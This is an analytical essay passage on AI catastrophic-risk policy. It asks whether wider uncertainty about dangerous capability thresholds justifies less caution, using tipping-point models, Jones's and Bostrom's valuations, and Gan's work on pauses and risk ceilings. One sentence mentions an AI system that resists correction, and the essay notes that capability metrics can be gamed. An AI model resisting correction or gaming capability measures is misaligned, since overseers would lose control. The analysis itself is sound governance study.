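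Developers' published danger levels are hard to compare. For cyberattacks, OpenAI's "High" level describes what a model can do, such as automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. Google DeepMind's level depends on how much extra harm the model would cause, so the same model could reach OpenAI's level without reaching Google's. OpenAI also has a higher "Critical" level with no equivalent elsewhere, and Anthropic's policy has no level for cyberattacks.

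For misuse, Anterola and colleagues convert all of these into expected yearly harm. For each type of attack, they multiply the number of attempts by the chance of success and the damage per success, then subtract the same figure for a world without AI. They also multiply by a factor for how the company releases the model, which is 1 for ordinary public access, lower for restricted access, and possibly higher if anyone can download the model.

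Small gains in ability can matter a great deal in this calculation. If an attack has four steps, each with a 50% chance of success, the whole attack works about 6% of the time. An AI that raises the chance of success at each step to 60% more than doubles the overall chance, to about 13%.

For cyberattacks, Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. If AI increased the number of attacks by 1% and changed nothing else, the extra harm would be about $5 billion a year, but could be anywhere from $1 billion to $10 billion. The same model could therefore fall on either side of a $5 billion limit. Anterola and colleagues call their parameter values illustrative. Their evidence is weakest on how much restricting access reduces harm, which matters a great deal to a company deciding how to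 release a model.

They conclude that the evidence on biological weapons is too thin to support any number. Developers therefore have no agreed figure for the danger level where the cannot-rule-out rule has had the most effect.

For automated AI research, they measure AI progress, establish its normal trend, and check whether a model breaks that trend. They argue that the resulting minimum level covers the wording of all three companies. This approach needs no estimate of harm, but companies would still have to agree on the normal trend and on how much of any acceleration comes from AI. METR and Anthropic worked from the same confidential data but could not settle whether the July models had crossed such a level.

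## Would wider uncertainty about dangerous AI capability levels justify less caution?

Developers who apply safeguards unless they can rule out that a model has reached a dangerous capability level keep a wider safety margin when they are more uncertain about that level. A lake manager who weighs gains against risks also widens the margin as uncertainty grows, but may have good reason to narrow it once uncertainty is large enough. If AI development works like the lake, the developers' rule could be too strict when the dangerous level is very uncertain.

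### The case for carrying on

If AI capability is the stock, the threshold is the unknown level at which models become able to cause a catastrophe. Two developers both have models at 490 on some scale, and both initially expected the threshold to be at 500 on average. The first was sure it lay between 490 and 510, so it sees a 5% chance that the next unit of capability will cross it. The second thought it could be anywhere from 0 to 1,000. Since nothing has gone wrong so far, the second developer now places it between 490 and 1,000 and sees a 0.2% chance that the next unit will cross it.

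If they stop, both developers give up the same medicines, software and other benefits that the next unit would have brought, but the first avoids about 25 times as much risk as the second. For the second developer, no stopping point is much better than the points near it, so stopping anywhere means giving up large gains for very little safety.

No one appears to have published this argument about AI, so it is an inference from Brozović and Schlenker's lake model. Koh and Sanguanmoo come closest in *Technology Speed Limits* (2026), where they write that the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments looks premature in hindsight. Their reasons are that more powerful systems have not caused significant harm and that building them has taught people a great deal. This is an argument about what developers learn by going ahead, not a claim that uncertainty makes stopping less useful.

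Others argue that this uncertainty justifies more caution. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a treaty that would ban AI training runs above 10²⁴ computing operations, about a quarter of what DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, had already used. They argue that the limit should be low because nobody knows how large a training run must be to produce dangerous capabilities, and setting the limit too high could be disastrous. Their conclusion depends on the claim about disaster, because uncertainty about the threshold alone is equally consistent with the case for carrying on.

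The blog post *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* argues that we can't reasonably be confident that the risk from AI is negligible, or ignore the risk if it is not negligible. This supports some caution, but does not settle whether caution should keep increasing as uncertainty grows.

### How far ahead, and in which direction

Suppose today's best models are at 0 on a capability scale and have not crossed the danger level. If the danger level is μ units ahead on average, the widest uniform distribution with that average runs from 0 to 2μ. The next unit then has a 1 in 2μ chance of crossing it, which is 2.5% for an average of 20 units and 0.1% for 500. So under a uniform distribution, a developer can think the danger level is "almost anywhere" only if they expect it to be far off on average. A developer who expects it to be close can widen the range further only by becoming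 more optimistic and moving the average further away.

This limit explains the condition from the total-loss model, where crossing the threshold destroys everything. If the stake is at least twice the gain at the average danger level, more uncertainty always increases caution, because even under the widest possible belief, the expected loss from the first unit is at least as large as its benefit.

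Today's models are close to or past the capability levels that companies have set for several dangers. Anthropic already treats some models as having reached its level for known biological and chemical weapons, and METR considered it plausible that models had crossed the level for automated AI research. If real harm begins near those levels, the case for continuing to build more capable models is weak. It is stronger for dangers that most people would place far beyond current models.

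Whether a belief has widened evenly depends on the scale used to measure the threshold. Suppose one developer thinks danger is equally likely to begin at 10²⁵ or 10²⁷ training operations, and another thinks it is equally likely to begin at 10²⁴ or 10²⁸. Both beliefs have the same average in powers of ten, but the second has an average about ten times higher in operations, so the second developer is more optimistic as well as less sure. The lake result requires a scale on which each unit brings the same benefit, and nobody has established which scale that is for AI.

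Some uncertainty about AI is also one-sided. Scher and colleagues note that better algorithms and data keep raising what a model can do with a given amount of training. The number of training operations needed to reach a dangerous capability level therefore falls over time, and uncertainty about how fast it falls mostly adds lower possible thresholds.

*Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), an earlier paper by Koh and Sanguanmoo, describes technologies whose harms are rare and extreme, such as an engineered pandemic. As long as no disaster happens, people grow steadily more optimistic that the technology is safe. A developer who goes further for this reason is acting on a higher estimate of the capability level at which AI becomes dangerous, not on a wider range of possible levels. That estimate can be wrong if the effects of crossing the level take years to appear, or if nobody has yet seriously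 tried to misuse the models.

### Releases and jumps

The argument for continuing compares one more unit of activity with one less, but some of the most important AI decisions are all-or-nothing. A developer either publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, or keeps them private. Once the weights are public, the developer cannot recall the copies.

Suppose a finished model is at 80 and the average danger level for a public release is 100, with every level in the range equally likely. The chance that releasing the model crosses the danger level is zero if the range is 90 to 110, 30% if it is 50 to 150, and 40% if it is 0 to 200. A yes-or-no release decision depends on this total chance, not the marginal risk. For any model below the average, the total chance rises as the range widens, so wider uncertainty is a reason to hold back. For a model at 120, widening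 the range lowers the chance from 100% to 70% and then 60%, but releasing it is still a bad choice if the loss is large.

It also matters whether a release is permanent. As with the lake, permanent damage is a larger loss, so it takes much more uncertainty to justify less caution. A company that runs a model only on its own computers can limit how long damage lasts by adding filters or withdrawing the model, although it cannot undo an attack that has already happened. Losing control of an AI system that resists correction would be among the most lasting kinds of damage.

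Capability can also jump between one model and the next. The best score on Epoch AI's capabilities index has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before, according to its *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a lab whose AI systems speed up its research. In the main scenario, the lab takes 18 months to go from fully automated software engineering to AI that outperforms top human experts at almost everything, and it covers the upper half of that range in the last three months.

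When capability advances in jumps, building the next model is also a yes-or-no choice. If a developer at 85 can only go to 105, the chance of crossing is 75% under "90 to 110", 31% under "50 to 150" and 17% under "0 to 200". For a jump from 60 to 80, the chances are zero, 22% and 14%. Wider uncertainty makes a jump look safer if the jump passes the most likely danger level. If the jump falls short of that level, the danger first rises and then falls as uncertainty widens, as it does for a single-unit step.

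### How much is there to lose?

Whether the stake is more than twice the gain depends on how people value extra income and extra years of life. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks how long a society should run an AI that raises incomes by 10% a year and has a 1% chance each year of ending humanity. He stresses that the risk figure is made up. In the United States, a year of life is worth about six times a year's consumption, and this multiple rises as people get richer. Society should stop when the multiple reaches 10, the growth rate divided by the yearly risk.

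Under logarithmic utility, each doubling of income adds the same amount to well-being. The multiple then reaches 10 only when incomes have grown 55-fold, so society should run the AI for 40 years and accept a one in three chance of extinction. If the value of extra income falls faster (a risk aversion of 2), society should stop after 4.5 years, with incomes up by 57% and a 4% chance of extinction. In that case, even unlimited income would make life only a sixth more valuable than it is today. If the risk is 2% a year, the target multiple is 5, below today's 6, so society should not start under either assumption.

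Jones's model has a constant yearly risk and no threshold, but we can use his valuations in the total-loss model. We measure capability by the income it would bring and suppose that the average danger level, counted in doublings, is at 55 times today's income. The next table shows where a planner should stop as the range of possible danger levels widens evenly around that point. Figures are multiples of today's income.

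| Danger level lies between | Best stop, logarithmic utility | Best stop, risk aversion of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 and 150 | 20 | 20 |
| 7.4 and 400 | 7.4 | 7.4 |
| 1.9 and 1,500 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| 1.2 and 2,400 | 2.5 | 1.22 |
| 1 and 3,000 | 2.7 | 1.25 |

With logarithmic utility, life today is worth 6 on Jones's scale, which is less than twice the gain of 4 at the average danger level, so the reversal appears. With a risk aversion of 2, the first income gains are worth just as much, but later ones are worth almost nothing. The reversal still occurs but is too small to matter. If the average danger level came at 20 times today's income or less, caution would rise with uncertainty throughout both columns.

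Uncertainty about the yearly risk can also justify less caution in Jones's own model. Under logarithmic utility, a planner who is sure that the risk is 1.5% a year should run the AI for 6.7 years. One who thinks that 1% and 2% are equally likely should run it for 7.5 years, because each year of survival makes the lower figure more likely. But the uncertain planner also expects the catastrophe later, after 75 years on average instead of 67. A planner who is sure that the risk is 1.33%, which also gives an average of 75 years, should run the AI for 15 years, so the uncertain planner is more cautious by that comparison.

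Jones adds an exception. If AI also lowers death rates, people gain years of life, which do not lose value the way extra income does. Large risks can then be acceptable even with high risk aversion.

Bostrom (2026) bases his whole case in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on this kind of gain. He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence could reduce everyone's death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old, raising life expectancy to about 1,400 years. Under these assumptions, launching it immediately raises life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97%. He also points out that 170,000 people die every day without it.

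In the total-loss model, Bostrom's stake is 40 years and his gain is 1,360 years. Because the stake is far less than twice the gain, a developer who shared his values should become less careful once uncertainty passed a moderate level. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the stake would be exactly twice the gain, and the highest acceptable risk would be 33% instead of 97%. On this count, wide uncertainty can justify less caution only if developers expect more than 20 extra years per person by the time they reach the average danger level.

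In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom counts only people who are already alive. He notes that counting all possible future people can make very long delays best, if they make extinction less likely. In the LessWrong discussion of the paper, one reader objected that ordinary people also want their children to live happy lives and the world not to end. The reply was that concern for children does favour waiting longer, but concern for parents favours waiting less, and that the narrow view is one part of a more complex ethics.

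Both the total-loss model and Bostrom's 97% calculation treat the gains from going further as lost forever if development stops. A pause only postpones them. At a discount rate of 4%, postponing a permanent gain by ten years loses about a third of its value. A catastrophe would destroy the remaining two-thirds, so that amount is part of the stake. For pauses of up to about ten years, the stake is therefore at least twice the gain from not pausing, even for a developer with nothing else to lose. This holds only if the developer can safely go at least as far as the average danger level after the pause. In that case, wider uncertainty should increase caution, however wide the range of beliefs becomes. The argument doesn't apply to people who would die during the pause, because they would lose the gains entirely.

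### Danger per month and danger per step

Gan takes from Bostrom's earlier work a distinction between two sources of danger. State hazard comes from having a model of a given capability in use, and it adds up month by month. Step hazard comes from building a more capable model whose properties nobody knows yet, and it adds up with each unit of capability gained.

An unknown threshold with immediate effects produces only step hazard. The chance of crossing it between capability levels 50 and 60 is the same whether the increase takes a month or ten years, and a developer who stops at 60 faces no further danger.

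State hazard is different because it continues after a developer stops building more capable models. If running a model carries a 1% chance of catastrophe each month, running it for a year carries about an 11% chance. The developer can reduce that danger by using the model less, guarding it better or switching it off, but not by declining to build the next one. The lake result concerns where to stop, so it does not apply to how much to use an existing model.

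*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) shows that the best policy can differ greatly between the two kinds of hazard. If the hazard depends only on the level of technology, faster progress reduces the total danger or leaves it unchanged, because society spends less time at each risky level. Stopping forever at a level with any constant hazard makes catastrophe eventually certain. In the paper's simulation, a sudden ten-year leap forward raises the chance of long-run survival by about 0.7 percentage points, from 65%.

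If the hazard comes from the steps of progress, the effect of speed depends on how strongly it raises the danger. One paper lets the yearly hazard vary with the speed of progress raised to a power. At a power of 1, speed makes no difference to the total risk, as with an unknown threshold. Above 1, going faster is more dangerous, and below 1 it is safer. If a planner also chooses safety measures well, speed reduces danger over a wider range of powers. The paper warns that this doesn't count against regulating risky technologies, and that bad policy can reverse the conclusion.

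In Gan's main scenario, the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75%, split equally between state and step hazard. If safety research achieves nothing, cutting research's share of computing power from 50% to 7.7% lengthens the period from 18 months to 30 and raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. If safety research works as well as Gan assumes, a 12-month pause at the start that moves research computing into safety cuts the chance from 75% to 15%. The value of restraint in this scenario therefore depends mostly on how people use the extra time.

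### What a guarantee requires

Gan's paper responds to proposals for pacing AI development. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, suggests capping the risk from each leading company at, for example, 1% a month, as judged by outside assessors. It also thinks that if the leading developers halted, their closest rival would catch up in about a year. Gan therefore asks whether a regulator can promise both to cap the monthly risk and to meet a deadline that allows at most 12 months of delay.

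The answer depends on how much protection safety research provides, which nobody has measured. In the scenario, the final model would be about 57 times too dangerous without any safety knowledge, so the lab has to halve the hazard 5.8 times. If the lab puts all its computing power into safety research, and that research is as productive as Gan's fit to the AI Futures Project's judgments, each halving takes 2.9 months. The total is 17.2 months, and the deadline leaves 30. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as the fitted value, 30 months is too short, and no rule can keep both promises.

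Knowing that productivity is above 57% is not quite enough, because the lab also has to develop the models. Gan's best-performing plan puts all computing power into safety for a year and then repeats the original development path a year late. Computing power has grown by then, so the same path takes a smaller share of it. With this plan, the lab can keep both promises if productivity is at least 69% of the fitted value.

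A regulator who wants a guarantee must plan for the lowest productivity it cannot rule out, so the range of values it considers possible matters even if the average stays at the fitted value. If it can rule out anything below the fitted value, the plan of this type with the smallest loss has the lab work only on safety for 7.5 months, and customers lose 4.1% of five years of AI services. If it can rule out only values below 69% of the fitted value, the lab needs the full year, customers receive no services for 30 months, and the five-year loss is 13%. If the range runs from 50% to 150%, the guarantee is impossible.

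Wider uncertainty thus tightens the rule until the regulator can no longer keep both the ceiling and the deadline, and has to give up one. In Gan's simulations, keeping to the ceiling causes a delay of 25 months if productivity is half the fitted value and 52 months if it is a quarter. If the regulator keeps the deadline and can rule out only productivity below half the fitted value, the lowest possible ceiling for the three leading companies together is about 8% a month, compared with 4.9% in the main scenario. The regulator would then be less cautious under wider uncertainty, but only because it could not meet the deadline with a stricter ceiling.

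A planner who weighs average gains and losses instead of demanding a guarantee may respond differently. In Bostrom's model, the best delay is longest when safety research progresses at a middling rate. If progress is very fast, the risk soon falls and a long wait is unnecessary. If it is very slow, waiting achieves little, so launching early is usually better. The lake manager likewise relaxes when restraint removes little risk.

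The uncertainty in Gan's analysis is about how productive safety research is, not where a threshold lies. His numbers are also based on one group's judgments, and he notes that other forecasts of catastrophe are far below 75%.

### Testing, safeguards and smaller steps

Stopping is only one form of caution, and some other forms become more valuable as uncertainty grows. In the one-shot lake model, where tipping causes a loss of 100, a safeguard that halves this loss is worth 50 times the probability of tipping. At the optimal stock, that is about 1 unit when the spread σ is 5, 8 units when it is 24.2 and 15 units when it is 35. As σ rises from 24.2 to 35, the manager should narrow the safety margin, but the safeguard nearly doubles in value. The safeguard's value depends on the total probability of tipping, while the benefit of a little more restraint depends on how much it lowers that probability.

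Wider uncertainty also makes better knowledge more valuable. Learning the exact threshold before choosing is worth about 12 units to the lake manager when σ is 5, and 36 units when σ is 50. For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues identify experts' estimates of how much AI helps at each stage of an attack as key missing information. A developer who is very unsure of the danger level therefore has a stronger reason to pay for such estimates than one who is nearly certain, even if the nearly certain developer has a stronger reason to stop.

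Smaller steps help only if developers learn something between them. If survival is the only evidence, ten small steps have the same total chance of crossing a fixed threshold as one large step of the same total size, as Diekert found for shared resources. Tests and minor incidents can warn developers before they cross it, and a warning is more likely if each new model is only slightly stronger than the last.

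Koh and Sanguanmoo study a rule of this kind, in which the regulator caps how far a company may scale up a technology in each period and raises the cap as its own information improves. Scaling up and waiting both provide information, but scaling up cannot be undone and waiting delays the benefits. The company may know more than the regulator, and it is more willing to take risks because it keeps more of the gains or bears less of the harm.

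They prove that this cap gives the best guaranteed result whatever the company knows and however much it likes risk. A company that chooses to stay below the cap must have had bad news or expect useful news soon. If that is enough to make a risk-seeking company wait, society gains from the delay too. In their model, the technology is either good or bad, with no threshold, and they don't determine how high the cap should be. The theorem therefore supports moving the cap as evidence arrives, but doesn't show whether wider uncertainty should raise or lower the initial cap.

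On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed something similar for the whole industry, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. AI companies would agree on a series of limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, and show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Companies could set these limits without knowing where the danger lies, because the burden of proof would be on the company that wants to go further.

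The limits need a scale, and OpenAI suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also expects that it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour. If he is right, models with the same score could differ greatly in how dangerous they are, and the score at which models become dangerous would fall towards scores that now look safe. A poor scale would therefore widen uncertainty about that threshold mostly on the low side, which is a reason for more caution. It would also make a better scale worth developing.

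### When rivals keep going

One developer's restraint removes less of the total danger if others carry on, whether or not anyone knows which capability level is dangerous. As in the group experiments, each party then has less reason to stop than the group does. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) estimates that, in its scenario, a leading country could halt for 12 months before a rival six months behind caught up. Catching up takes that long because the rival initially gets about 81% of its progress from the leader's discoveries, and this source runs out as the gap closes.

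Computing power keeps growing while both countries pause, so a country that cheats could catch up faster and faster. The agreement in Gan's example can therefore last about 19 months, or about 25 if both countries also do safety research that the other can verify. Halving the cost of monitoring extends it to about 32 months. These figures depend on assumed national payoffs, but they suggest that a pause has to produce useful safety research or better tests within a few years, before the agreement becomes too expensive to police.
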